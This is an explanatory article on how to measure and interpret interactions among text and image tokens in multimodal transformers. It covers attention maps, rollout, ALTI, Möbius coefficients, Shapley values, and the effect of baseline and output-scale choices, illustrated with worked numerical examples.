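# Explaining Interactions Among Tokens in Multimodal Transformers

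## What are tokens, modalities and attention, and where do modalities meet?

A multimodal transformer is a neural network that takes in more than one type of input, or modality, such as text, images or audio, and combines them into one output, such as an answer, a caption, a label or a matching score. The network first splits its inputs into small units called tokens, and all later computation runs on these. Explaining interactions among tokens means finding out which tokens the network used jointly, rather than which were important individually.

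Suppose a model receives a photograph of a red ball on a lawn and the question "Is the ball red?". A well-founded "yes" depends on the combination of the word "ball", the word "red" and the part of the photograph that shows the ball. But a model can also answer "yes" without using the photograph, if most questions of that form in its training data had that answer. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025), in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, a review of explanation methods for multimodal models, mention that VQAv2, a dataset of questions about images, pairs each question with a positive and a negative image to reduce this kind of language bias. The output alone doesn't show whether the model used the photograph, since the answer is "yes" either way.

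### From a question and a photograph to tokens

A program called a tokenizer cuts the question into word pieces. Common words usually stay whole and rare ones break into fragments, so "Is the ball red?" probably becomes five tokens: "Is", "the", "ball", "red" and the question mark. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. It used a vocabulary of about 37,000 word pieces for English and German, and the base model's embeddings had 512 numbers each.

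The photograph is commonly cut into a grid of small squares, or patches, and a learned layer turns each patch into a vector of the same length as the word vectors. A picture 224 pixels square, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 14 × 14 = 196 image tokens. The ball may be spread over a dozen of these tokens, in which case the link between the word "ball" and the ball in the picture involves more than two tokens. Some earlier models instead used regions from an object detector, where a single token may cover the whole ball. *Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (Dang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows in its overview of such models that video and audio are also turned from raw input into tokens and then embeddings.

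Attention by itself ignores order, so the transformer adds a position encoding to each embedding. This makes "ball" in third place differ from "ball" in first place. Patches need a similar encoding so that the model can tell the top of the picture from the bottom.

### One attention layer, step by step

The model now holds 201 vectors, five for words and 196 for patches. If it processes them all together, an attention layer updates each vector with information from the others.

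The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. *Machine Learning* (2025) interprets a key as a detector for certain types of query that routes attention to the matching value. To update the token "red", the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token, including "red" itself. These dot products are scores, and a high score means a good match. The layer then divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector. It does this because vectors with many entries tend to produce large dot products, which would push the next step into a range where training barely progresses.

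That next step is the softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are the attention weights: positive numbers that add up to 1 for each query. Finally the layer adds up all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

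Suppose, with invented numbers, that "red" has a scaled score of 1 with "ball", 2 with a patch that shows the ball and 0 with a patch of grass, ignoring all other tokens. The softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. If the score for "ball" rises from 1 to 2, the weight on the ball patch drops to about 0.47, although its own score hasn't changed. This matters when comparing attention weights, because they always sum to 1 and each one therefore depends on all the scores.

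A layer does all this several times in parallel, in separate attention heads with their own learned matrices, then joins the results and mixes them with one more matrix. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues has eight heads per layer and six layers in its encoder, the part that processes the input. An encoder of that size would therefore have 48 attention weights from "red" to any one patch, one for each head in each layer.

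The layer adds the result of the attention step to the token's old vector, through what is called a residual connection, and then rescales the sum. The token "red" therefore carries its earlier content forward whatever the attention weights are. Kibria and colleagues remark that residual connections account for a significant share of the information flow in transformers and that explanation research has not examined them thoroughly. A small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately, so attention is the only step in this type of encoder that moves information between tokens. But the feed-forward network can combine what attention has gathered in ways that the attention weights do not reflect.

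### Four designs

Whether the word "red" and the ball patch ever stand in the same attention layer depends on the architecture.

In a dual encoder, the modalities meet only when the model compares its final text and image vectors. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, has one encoder that turns the text into a single vector and another that does the same for the image. Its output is the similarity of the two, computed as the dot product of the vectors after they are scaled to length 1. CLIP cannot answer the question in words, but it can score "a red ball" and "a blue ball" against the photograph, and the higher-scoring caption serves as the answer. No attention weight connects a word with a patch, so a method that reads only attention maps cannot detect interactions between them, even though they can jointly affect the score through the dot product.

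Joint self-attention is the opposite case. "Self-attention" means that queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence, and here the sequence consists of the text tokens followed by the image tokens. *Vision-and-Language Pretraining* (2022), a survey, calls this the single-stream architecture and lists VisualBERT and VL-BERT among its representatives. The modalities meet in every layer. With $T$ for text and $I$ for image, the matrix of scores splits into four blocks, as *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) points out:

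$$QK^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}Q_TK_T^{\top} & Q_TK_I^{\top}\\ Q_IK_T^{\top} & Q_IK_I^{\top}\end{pmatrix}$$

The top row holds the text-text block and the text-image block, where queries come from words and keys from patches. The bottom row holds the image-text block, where queries come from patches and keys from words, and the image-image block. The blocks differ greatly in size. For the ball question, one head has 40,401 scores, of which 25 are text-text, 980 are text-image, 980 are image-text and 38,416 are image-image. The softmax runs along a whole row, so words and patches share a fixed total weight, and more weight from "red" to the picture leaves less for the question.

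A third design has separate streams for text and image and links them by cross-attention, in which the queries come from one modality and the keys and values from the other. *DeVLBert* (2020) writes the language side, leaving out details of notation, as

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_TK_I^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_I,$$

and the visual side with the two letters exchanged. ViLBERT and LXMERT belong to this family. *Finding Structural Knowledge in Multimodal-BERT* (2022) describes the usual arrangement: each stream first processes its own modality, and after that layers within the modalities alternate with layers between them. The literature calls these models dual-stream, which is easy to confuse with "dual encoder", but a dual encoder has no cross-attention.

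*Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* treats the attention in dual-stream models as a restricted version of joint attention, in which each layer computes only some of the four blocks. In a cross-attention layer, the softmax runs over patches alone, so the weights from "red" to the picture add up to 1 even when nothing in the picture is relevant. A weight of 0.3 on the ball patch therefore means something different in such a layer than in VisualBERT. Many models have cross-attention in only one direction. Kibria and colleagues count 13 studies with a single cross-attention branch and six with cross-attention in both directions.

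Text-generating models such as LLaVA treat the picture as part of the prompt. An image encoder produces vectors for the image, a learned projection maps them into the space of the word embeddings, and a language model processes them in one sequence with the question and generates the answer token by token. Flamingo also generates text, but it feeds the image into the language model through added cross-attention layers. Generation also restricts each token to attending only to itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this in their decoder, the part that produces text, by setting the scores of forbidden links to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. If a model applies this rule strictly and the image tokens come before the question, they cannot attend to it, so the image-text block is empty. The language model then computes the same patch vectors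 whatever the user asks, and the question and the picture can meet only at the positions of the question and the answer.

### Scores for single tokens

Most explanation methods began as first-order attribution, which gives each token a single importance score for one output $f$, such as the model's score for the answer "yes". Nearly every method for interactions builds on one of two basic ways to measure a token's importance.

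A gradient is the rate at which $f$ changes when a number in the input changes very slightly. A word like "red" can't change slightly, so for text the gradient refers to the numbers in the embedding. Gradients take little compute and are specific to the chosen output, but they only describe how $f$ behaves very close to the actual input. When a model already assigns a very high probability to its answer, the gradient for a decisive word can be close to zero.

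Masking hides a token and records how much $f$ drops. It needs no access to the inside of the model. Dang and colleagues cite perturbation methods that alter regions of an image in this way and draw a map of those that affect the prediction most. (Engineers also say "mask" for the rule that blocks attention to later tokens, but that is a fixed part of the model and explains nothing.)

One can hide a token by removing it or by replacing it with a baseline meant to be uninformative, such as padding for a word or a black square for a patch. Some gradient methods also need a baseline. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the actual input. The choice of baseline can affect the result. In a question about the colour of a red ball, a black square over the ball may suggest that the ball is black, and the drop in $f$ then mixes the effect of losing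 the red patch with the effect of adding the black one.

Single scores also can't show whether the model compared two tokens, whichever baseline is used. Suppose "red" and the ball patch both score high. A model that compares the word with the patch's colour can produce the same two scores as a model in which the word and any bright red area each push the answer toward "yes" independently.

### Three levels of interaction, and a claim to test

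Tokens interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and Kibria and colleagues distinguish three levels at which this happens. Tokens can interact within a modality, as "ball" and "red" do in the question. A token of one modality can interact with a token of another, as "red" does with the ball patch. Groups of several tokens, possibly from several modalities, can also interact, as "ball", "red" and the patch do together. The ball question seems to need this group interaction, because "red" has to apply to the ball and not to a red bucket beside it.

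"Explaining Interactions Among Tokens in Multimodal Transformers" claims that attention-based methods, and composite methods that weight attention maps with gradients or relevance scores, can effectively capture only interactions within a modality and between cross-modal pairs. It also claims that model-agnostic methods, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, tend to capture only interactions within a modality and require more computation. If this is right, no common method captures interactions among groups of tokens.

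The claim rests on a reading of 52 studies from January 2020 to January 2024, not on an experiment, and the evidence is uneven. The review classifies 18 of the studies as explaining their models with attention, eight with composite methods and only two with model-agnostic methods. One of these two used LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of an input, to explain a detector of social media rumours. The other used SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, to explain a malware detector. Both scored single features, which shows how researchers used these tools in two cases but gives little evidence of what hiding parts of an input can reveal. A third study, on matching sketches with photographs, hid parts of the input to find the most influential *pairs* of tokens, but the review classifies it as hybrid because it also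 used attention maps. In their revised text of June 2026, Kibria and colleagues call three newer model-agnostic methods promising (DIME, InterSHAP and MultiSHAP). All three aim to separate cross-modal interactions from the contributions of single modalities.

The sample also limits how widely the claim applies. About 31% of the publications concern models that process one source through several channels, which is only loosely multimodal. The review was also not designed to include large general-purpose models, so it mostly omits systems like LLaVA.

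The part about attention and groups looks the most solid, because an attention matrix has an entry for every pair of tokens and none for a triple. It is less clear that attention captures pairs, because whether the size of an entry reflects any effect on the answer is in dispute, as the review acknowledges. The part about model-agnostic methods looks weakest. A researcher can hide two or three tokens at once, in any mix of modalities. The obstacle is the number of sets to try, since 201 tokens form 20,100 pairs and 1,333,300 triples.

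## What does it mean for tokens to interact?

Two tokens interact when the effect of one on the output depends on whether the other is visible. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) gives nearly the same definition for inputs of every kind.

To put a number on this, let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are visible and a baseline stands in for the others. For two tokens $i$ and $j$, the interaction is

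$$v(i,j)-v(i)-v(j)+v(\text{none}).$$

The last term, $v(\text{none})$, adds back the output the model gives even with everything hidden. Both $v(i)$ and $v(j)$ include that amount, so subtracting them removes it once too often. The formula can also be written as $[v(i,j)-v(j)]-[v(i)-v(\text{none})]$, which is the effect of revealing $i$ when $j$ is visible, minus its effect when $j$ is hidden.

The formula does not depend on modality or architecture. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) use this kind of output for dual encoders such as CLIP, where $v(S)$ is the similarity between a partly masked image and a partly masked caption.

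Take a model with only three tokens: the words "red" (r) and "ball" (b), and a patch that shows the ball (p). Suppose its score for the answer "yes" has these invented values:

| Visible tokens | none | r | b | p | r, b | r, p | b, p | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score $v$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

The patch alone gives 1, perhaps because bright objects often appeared with the answer "yes" in training. The two words together also give 1 without any picture, which would be a language bias. The interaction between "red" and the patch is 3 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 2. The word "red" does not change the score by itself, but with the patch visible it raises the score from 1 to 3.

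### Four things that are easy to mistake for an interaction

A token's importance is different from its interactions. "Red" has no effect alone but still interacts with the image patch. In a model that only adds up evidence, a token can have a large effect without interacting with any other token.

An attention link between two tokens does not establish that they interact, because the information that attention moves may not matter for the output. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, points out that masking a region with high attention can leave the prediction unchanged. Tokens can also interact without an attention link between them, as words and image patches can in CLIP.

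Semantic similarity and correlation belong to the data. Liang, Zadeh and Morency (2022), in *Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning*, call such relations connections, and distinguish them from interactions, which arise only when a system processes the modalities together. The word "ball" and a picture of a ball correspond in meaning, and they often occur together, whether or not any model uses them jointly. A model that answers from the question alone has a strong connection in its input and zero cross-modal interaction. (Liang and colleagues use "interaction" more broadly than the formula above, since they also count additive combinations of modalities.)

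Correlation can still affect the measurement, depending on how one hides a token. *Shapley Sets* (2023) contrasts $X_1+X_2+X_3$, where $X_2$ and $X_3$ are correlated in the data, with $X_1+2X_2X_3$, where the product is part of the model. If a fixed baseline replaces each hidden input, only the second function has an interaction. Suppose instead that each hidden input takes its expected value given the visible ones. If $X_2$ and $X_3$ are always equal, average 0, and are both 1 in the present case, seeing either one reveals the other. In the first function, each then contributes 2 alone, and together they also contribute 2. The interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, although the function only adds its inputs. Something similar can happen when a generative model fills in a hidden patch of the ball from the patches around it.

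### From pairs to sets of any size

The interaction between two tokens can depend on whether a third is visible. For "red" and "ball", the formula gives 1 when the patch is hidden and 8 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 3 when it is visible. Neither the word pair nor the patch produces the extra 2 alone, so it should be attributed to the three tokens as a group.

The Möbius transform makes this separation for every set. The coefficient of a set $S$ is

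$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T),$$

where the sum runs over all subsets $T$ of $S$, including the empty set and $S$ itself, and $|S|$ is the number of tokens in $S$. The signs alternate with the size of the subset. For a single token the coefficient is $v(i)-v(\text{none})$, and for a pair it is the interaction formula from above. In the example,

$$m(r)=0,\quad m(b)=0,\quad m(p)=1-0=1,$$
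$$m(r,b)=1-0-0+0=1,$$
$$m(r,p)=3-0-1+0=2,\qquad m(b,p)=3-0-1+0=2,$$
$$m(r,b,p)=8-(1+3+3)+(0+0+1)-0=2.$$

All three levels of interaction appear: the intra-modal interaction between the words is 1, the two cross-modal interactions are 2 each, and the group interaction is 2.

The transform loses no information, because adding up the coefficients of all subsets of $S$ gives back $v(S)$. The full set gives 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. Hiding the patch removes every coefficient that involves it, which sum to 7, and leaves the 1 that belongs to the two words. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) uses the transform to define a "pure interaction", an effect that belongs to one set of inputs and to none of its smaller subsets. Game theorists call the coefficients Harsanyi dividends.

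For example, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, gave the review "Her acting never fails to impress" to a version of the language model BERT trained to rate sentiment. "Never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative coefficient, but the pair had a strongly positive one. The whole sentence scored +0.98. Masking "never" removed every coefficient that involved it, and the score fell to −0.96.

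An input with $n$ tokens has $2^n$ coefficients, which is 8 in the small example and about $3\times10^{60}$ for a question and picture that together have 201 tokens. Most methods therefore compute only some of them or use an interaction index, which averages a pair's interaction over many contexts.

The average and the coefficient can differ a lot. Suppose a model scores 1 when all three tokens are visible and 0 otherwise. The coefficient for "red" and "ball" is 0, yet the two words interact strongly whenever the patch is visible. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) uses a definition that counts this as a pair interaction. Under that definition, a set of tokens interacts if the function cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one member of the set, so every pair inside an interacting triple interacts too. Saying that two tokens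 don't interact can therefore mean that the pair has no effect of its own, or it can be the much stronger claim that the two have no joint effect in any context.

### How a single score absorbs interactions

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the earnings of a group among its members. A token's Shapley value is the average change in $v$ it causes when the tokens are revealed one at a time, taken over every possible order. Three tokens have six orders. The patch adds 1 in the two orders where it comes first, 3 in the two where it comes second and 7 in the two where it comes last, so its Shapley value is 22/6, or 11/3.

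The Möbius coefficients give the same result more directly:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{m(S)}{|S|}.$$

Each set's coefficient is split equally among its members. The patch keeps its own 1, takes half of each of its two pairs and a third of the triple:

$$\phi_p=1+\tfrac{2}{2}+\tfrac{2}{2}+\tfrac{2}{3}=\tfrac{11}{3},\qquad \phi_r=\phi_b=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{2}{2}+\tfrac{2}{3}=\tfrac{13}{6}.$$

The three values add up to 8. They include the effects of the interactions, but nobody can recover the interactions from the values alone. For example, a second model that adds 11/3 when the patch is visible and 13/6 for each visible word has no interactions, yet it has the same Shapley values and the same score of 8 for the full input. When the patch is hidden, the first model's score falls to 1, while the second's falls only to about 4.3.

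Every first-order attribution, not only the Shapley value, gives the same result for many different models, because three numbers cannot determine seven coefficients. Which models get the same result depends on how the method splits the interactions. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, compare two methods on the function $x_1+x_1x_2^2$ with a baseline of zero. The Shapley value gives half of the product term to each input, while integrated gradients gives a third to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$. Both divide the term consistently, but neither shows that it was a joint effect.

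Agarwal illustrates the practical risk with a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a clinical note. A heatmap over the lungs and a highlight on the word "cough" both look sensible, but they could come from a model that combines the two inputs or from one that uses only the note. The example is hypothetical, and it is strongest as an argument against maps computed separately for each modality. If the model ignored the X-ray completely, Shapley values computed over both inputs together would already show this, because a token that never changes the output gets a value of 0.

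### What the sign means, and what it doesn't

A positive interaction means that two tokens together raise the output by more than the sum of their separate effects. This is usually called synergy, as with the two words and the patch. A negative interaction means that they raise it by less than that sum. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the common interpretation that positive values indicate complementary inputs and negative values indicate redundant ones.

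That reading is too quick for negative values, as some invented numbers show:

| Case | First token alone | Second token alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either token is enough | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| The second token cancels the first | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Two overlapping reasons against the output | −2 | −2 | −3 | +1 |

The first row shows redundancy. The word "ball" in a caption and a picture of a ball may each be enough for the label "toy". The second row shows suppression, as when "not" cancels "good". Both have an interaction of −3, but hiding one of two redundant tokens leaves the output unchanged, whereas hiding the suppressor raises it from 0 to 3. Telling the two cases apart also requires the separate scores.

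The third row shows that a positive interaction isn't always synergy in the everyday sense. Tsang and colleagues discuss the words "bad" and "awful" in a film review. Both lower the sentiment score, but they partly repeat each other, so the pair lowers it by less than the sum of their separate effects, and their interaction is positive. A reader who sees "bad, awful" marked as positive could easily think the model misread the review, so Tsang and colleagues instead report $v(\text{both})-v(\text{none})$ for such a pair, which is negative here. This is the pair's total effect, and it would be nonzero even if the two words didn't interact.

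*Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) treats the game-theoretic interaction score as synergy minus redundancy, so a score of zero could mean that neither is present or that the two cancel out. Information-theoretic measures try to estimate synergy and redundancy separately.

### Two meanings of "group interaction"

In the strict sense, a group interaction is a Möbius coefficient for three or more tokens, like the 2 for "red", "ball" and the patch. But people also speak of the interaction between the question and the picture, and there they treat each set of tokens as a single unit. The pair formula then applies to the units. With the two words as one unit and the patch as the other, it gives

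$$v(\text{all})-v(r,b)-v(p)+v(\text{none})=8-1-1+0=6.$$

This 6 is the sum of all coefficients that involve the patch and at least one word: 2 for "red" and the patch, 2 for "ball" and the patch, and 2 for all three. If the triple's coefficient were 0, the two units would still have an interaction of 4, all from pairs. So a large interaction between text and image is not evidence that the model combines more than two tokens at a time.

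A weakness of the strict sense is that it depends on where the tokenizer or patch grid splits the input. Suppose the ball covers two patches, and the model scores 2 when "red" and at least one of the patches are visible, and 0 otherwise. Then "red" has a coefficient of 2 with each patch, and the triple has a coefficient of −2 to correct for counting the same ball twice. If the model needs both patches to recognise the ball, both pairs have a coefficient of 0 and the triple has +2. In either case, treating the two patches as a unit gives one interaction of 2 between the word and the ball, which is probably what most people wanted to know. For words and objects, such units often make more sense than single tokens, provided there is a sound way to choose them.

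### Changing the baseline

The choice of baseline affects interactions as well as single scores. In the ball example, one could keep the patch visible and measure only the effects of the words. The baseline score is then 1, each word alone adds 2, and the interaction between the words is 3. With the patch hidden, the same words in the same model added nothing alone and had an interaction of 1.

An interaction can disappear when the baseline changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses a function of two inputs that is 1 for the input (1,1) and 0 when only one input is present. With a baseline of (0,0), the Shapley value gives each input 1/2 because the whole effect is joint. With a baseline of (1,0), the first input already has its final value, so revealing it changes nothing. The second input gets all the credit, and the interaction is 0. The paper calls the difference between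 these results disagreement without error.

In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) take the stricter view that some baselines are wrong. Their example, with its constant factor dropped, is the function $(x_1-2)(x_2-3)$, which equals 1 at the input $x_1=3$, $x_2=4$. With a baseline of 2 for the first input and 3 for the second, the only nonzero coefficient is a pair interaction of 1. With a baseline of 1 for both, the coefficients become 2 for the empty set, −4 and −3 for the single inputs and 6 for the pair. The Shapley values change from 1/2 each to −1 and 0. Ren and colleagues prove that with several wrong baseline values, one interaction can split into exponentially many smaller ones.

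Ren and colleagues also measured how much of the original effects remain under common baselines and how much those baselines add, as a ratio where lower is better. Setting hidden pixels to zero gave 1.17 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 0.66 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Using the average pixel value gave 0.30 and 0.80, so neither baseline was better on both datasets. The baselines they learned reached 0.22 and 0.12, but their method has an advantage on this measure because it looks for baselines that keep such effects small. It also assumes that the simplest set of interactions is the true one. That holds for a formula with a known structure, but nobody knows the true interactions in a trained transformer in advance.

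One can also average over a distribution of baselines instead of choosing one. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) treats a single baseline as the special case where all the probability is on one point. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one odd replacement, but one still has to choose the distribution.

### Changing the output scale

The output of a classifier can be a logit, which is the raw score before the model turns it into a probability, or the probability itself. For a yes/no answer, the logit is the logarithm of the odds. Suppose each of two tokens adds exactly 2 to the logit, whatever else is visible. There is no interaction in logits. In probabilities there usually is one, and its sign depends on where the model starts:

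| Logit with both hidden | Probability: none, one, both visible | Interaction in logits | Interaction in probabilities | Interaction in log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05, 0.27, 0.73 | 0 | +0.24 | −0.74 |
| −2 | 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 | 0 | 0 | −0.87 |
| 0 | 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.46 |

In the first row, the same two tokens are independent, synergistic or redundant depending on the column. In the last row, the interaction in probabilities is negative because a probability can't rise above 1, so the second token can add little more.

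Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found the same problem in first-order scores. In their model, which is additive in log-odds, a feature's Shapley value in log-odds depends only on that feature, but its Shapley value in probability also depends on the other feature's value and spread. Changing the scale can therefore change which feature matters most, and even whether a feature helped or hurt. They conclude that a model has no unique Shapley explanation. Statisticians have long had to deal with this dependence on scale, and *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines the absence of an interaction separately for differences in probability, log-probabilities and log-odds.

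Logits are often better for studying how a model combines evidence because, unlike probabilities, they have no ceiling at 1. Tsang and colleagues use them for classifiers. But someone who wants to know how often a diagnosis will change may care about the probability. A single logit can also mislead when there are more than two possible answers, because a token that raises the logits of all answers equally doesn't change the probabilities. Using the difference between the logits of two answers avoids this problem.

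### A property of the model or of the question?

An interaction score depends on both the model and the analyst's choices. Once the analyst has fixed the input, the baseline and the output scale, the model determines every value of $v$ and the Möbius transform has only one result. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove a similar uniqueness result for functions of continuous inputs. A score is therefore incomplete without its baseline and scale.

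Some conclusions depend less on these choices than others. In the ball example, "red" has no effect when everything else is hidden, but it raises the score when the patch is visible. Any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher preserves both facts, so the interaction between "red" and the patch stays positive. The group interaction, however, can change sign. Taking the square root of every score changes the coefficient for all three tokens from 2 to $\sqrt{8}-2\sqrt{3}$, or about −0.64.

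## What do attention weights reveal about links between tokens?

An attention weight measures how much one token drew on another within one head of one layer, but not whether doing so changed the answer, either by itself or in combination with a further token. Kibria and colleagues add that most attention-based explanations cover only self-attention within a modality, while cross-attention layers remain hard to interpret.

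### Reading a raw attention map

Each row of an attention map corresponds to a token being updated, and each column to a token that supplies information. To see which parts of a photograph the text token "red" attends to, one can overlay the weights from its row and the patch columns on the photograph as a heatmap. The same row contains the weight on "ball", which would be a link within the text.

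An attention map, unlike an interaction, has a direction. The word "red" may attend to the ball patch with a weight of 0.67, while the patch attends to "red" with a weight of 0.02. The usual terms can be confusing because researchers call it image-to-text flow when information moves from a patch to a word, even though the query comes from the word.

Attention totals for whole blocks are also hard to compare, because they depend on how many tokens each block contains. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 5 words and 196 image patches, 98% of it goes to the image, even though no patch gets more than any other token.

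*VL-InterpreT* (Aflalo, Du and colleagues, 2022) was an early tool for viewing the blocks. It shows the average attention within and between modalities for every head and layer, so users can find heads that link words with image regions. They can then select a token to see its weights as a heatmap over the picture and the text. The tool also plots how token vectors change from layer to layer. It is useful for finding candidate links to test by other means.

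LLaVA-1.5-7B, a large vision-language model that generates text, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. That makes 1,024 attention maps per question, too many to inspect individually, so people average them. Averaging can hide a head that specialises in one object. Suppose that in one of eight heads "red" puts 0.80 of its attention on the ball patch, and in each of the other seven only 0.02. The average is about 0.12, so a lawn patch that gets 0.15 in every head looks more important than the ball.

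Averaging attention weights over layers is also a problem because, by layer 20, the vector at the position of "red" contains information from many other tokens. A weight on that position is then no longer a weight on the word alone.

### Following attention through several layers

Attention rollout tries to trace the weights back to the original tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. The algorithm has three steps:

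1. Average the heads in each layer to get one matrix $W$ per layer.
2. Mix each matrix half and half with the identity matrix, $A=\tfrac12 W+\tfrac12 I$, to represent the residual connection.
3. Multiply the matrices, with the last layer on the left. For two layers, $R=A_2A_1$.

Take the tokens "red", "ball" and the ball patch, in that order, with invented weights. In the first layer "red" takes most of its information from the patch, and in the second layer "ball" takes most of its information from "red":

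$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0&0.8\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.6&0.4&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Mixing in the identity gives

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0&0.4\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.3&0.7&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and the product is

$$R=A_2A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0&0.4\\0.18&0.7&0.12\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The middle row is for "ball". Its last entry, 0.12, links "ball" to the patch, although "ball" has no attention weight on the patch in either layer. The link goes through "red", which gives 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

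Multiplying the layers in the wrong order, as $A_1A_2$, would give "ball" a score of 0 for the patch. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) print the product with the earliest layer first, an order that has to be reversed when rows are receiving tokens. They also depart from the original method by using only the last few layers of the vision encoder and averaging only the most focused heads in each. They report that the resulting maps sometimes fail to locate the relevant region.

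Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout with input gradients and with the effect of blanking out tokens in text models, and rollout agreed with both better than raw attention did. But rollout assumes that the residual connection always carries half of the information, and it ignores the contents of the value vectors. All its entries are zero or positive, so it can't show that one token suppressed another. It also gives the same result whichever answer one wants to explain, while composite methods use gradients to make the result specific to an answer.

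Attention rollout can't produce links between image and text tokens in a dual encoder such as CLIP. Both cross-modal blocks of the attention matrix are zero in every layer, so they stay zero when rollout multiplies the matrices together.

### Measuring the transformed vectors instead of the weights

A token can receive a large weight and still contribute almost nothing, if its value vector is short. ALTI, which stands for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions, addresses this. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) introduced it in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. (The "interactions" in the name are contributions of one token's vector to another, which is a different thing from the interactions defined in the previous section.)

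ALTI writes the output of an attention block for token $i$ as a sum of transformed vectors, one from each token $j$, plus a constant:

$$y_i=\sum_j T_i(x_j)+\varepsilon_i.$$

The transformation $T_i$ includes the attention weight, the value and output matrices, the residual connection and the rescaling. ALTI then asks how much shorter the output would be without token $j$'s part. It measures length by adding up the absolute values of the entries, sets negative results to zero and scales the results so that they add up to 1:

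$$c_{ij}\propto\max\bigl(0,\;\lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\bigr).$$

Suppose the new vector for "red" is (4, 2), with a length of 6, and has three parts:

| Source | Attention weight | Transformed vector | Length without it | ALTI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" itself | 0.1 | (1, 1) | 4 | 33% |
| Patch of grass | 0.8 | (0.2, 0) | 5.8 | 3% |
| Patch of the ball | 0.1 | (2.8, 1) | 2.2 | 63% |

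The heatmap of raw weights would highlight the grass, whereas ALTI highlights the ball. Like rollout, ALTI multiplies its matrices across layers to get scores for the whole network.

ALTI is a better account of how tokens mix, but it still treats the attention weights as given and leaves out the feed-forward networks, which may be a serious omission. Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, measured how much new content each part of a layer adds to the tokens' vectors, on a scale from 0 to 2. Across 15 variants of vision-language models, attention scored 0.06 and the feed-forward networks 0.21. They interpret this as attention mainly rearranging existing information and the feed-forward networks computing new features from it. If they are right, much of the combining happens after the step that attention maps describe.

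### High attention without interaction

Even perfect knowledge of the weights and vectors would leave the question of joint effects open, as a very small model can demonstrate. The last position in the sequence takes in the three tokens with weights $a_j$ that never change, and a linear readout $w$ turns the result into a score:

$$f=w\cdot\sum_j a_jv_j=\sum_j a_j\,(w\cdot v_j).$$

Suppose the attention weights are 0.1 for "red", 0.1 for "ball" and 0.8 for the patch, and the readout turns their value vectors into 2, 4 and 5. The score is 0.2 + 0.4 + 4.0 = 4.6. Hiding a token means replacing its value vector with zeros. With "ball" hidden, the score is 4.2 for "red" and the patch together, 0.2 for "red" alone, 4.0 for the patch alone and 0 when both are hidden too. The interaction between "red" and the patch is therefore 4.2 − 0.2 − 4.0 + 0 = 0. The patch receives 80% of the attention but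 has no interaction with either word.

In a second model, the weights depend on the input, as they do in a real transformer. The words themselves add nothing to the score. The last position puts 0.8 on the patch when "red" is visible and only 0.2 when "red" is hidden. The patch contributes 4.0 with "red" and 1.0 without it, so their interaction is 4 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 3. The two models can have the same attention map for the complete input, so that map alone can't show the interaction, which depends on how the weights change when a token is hidden.

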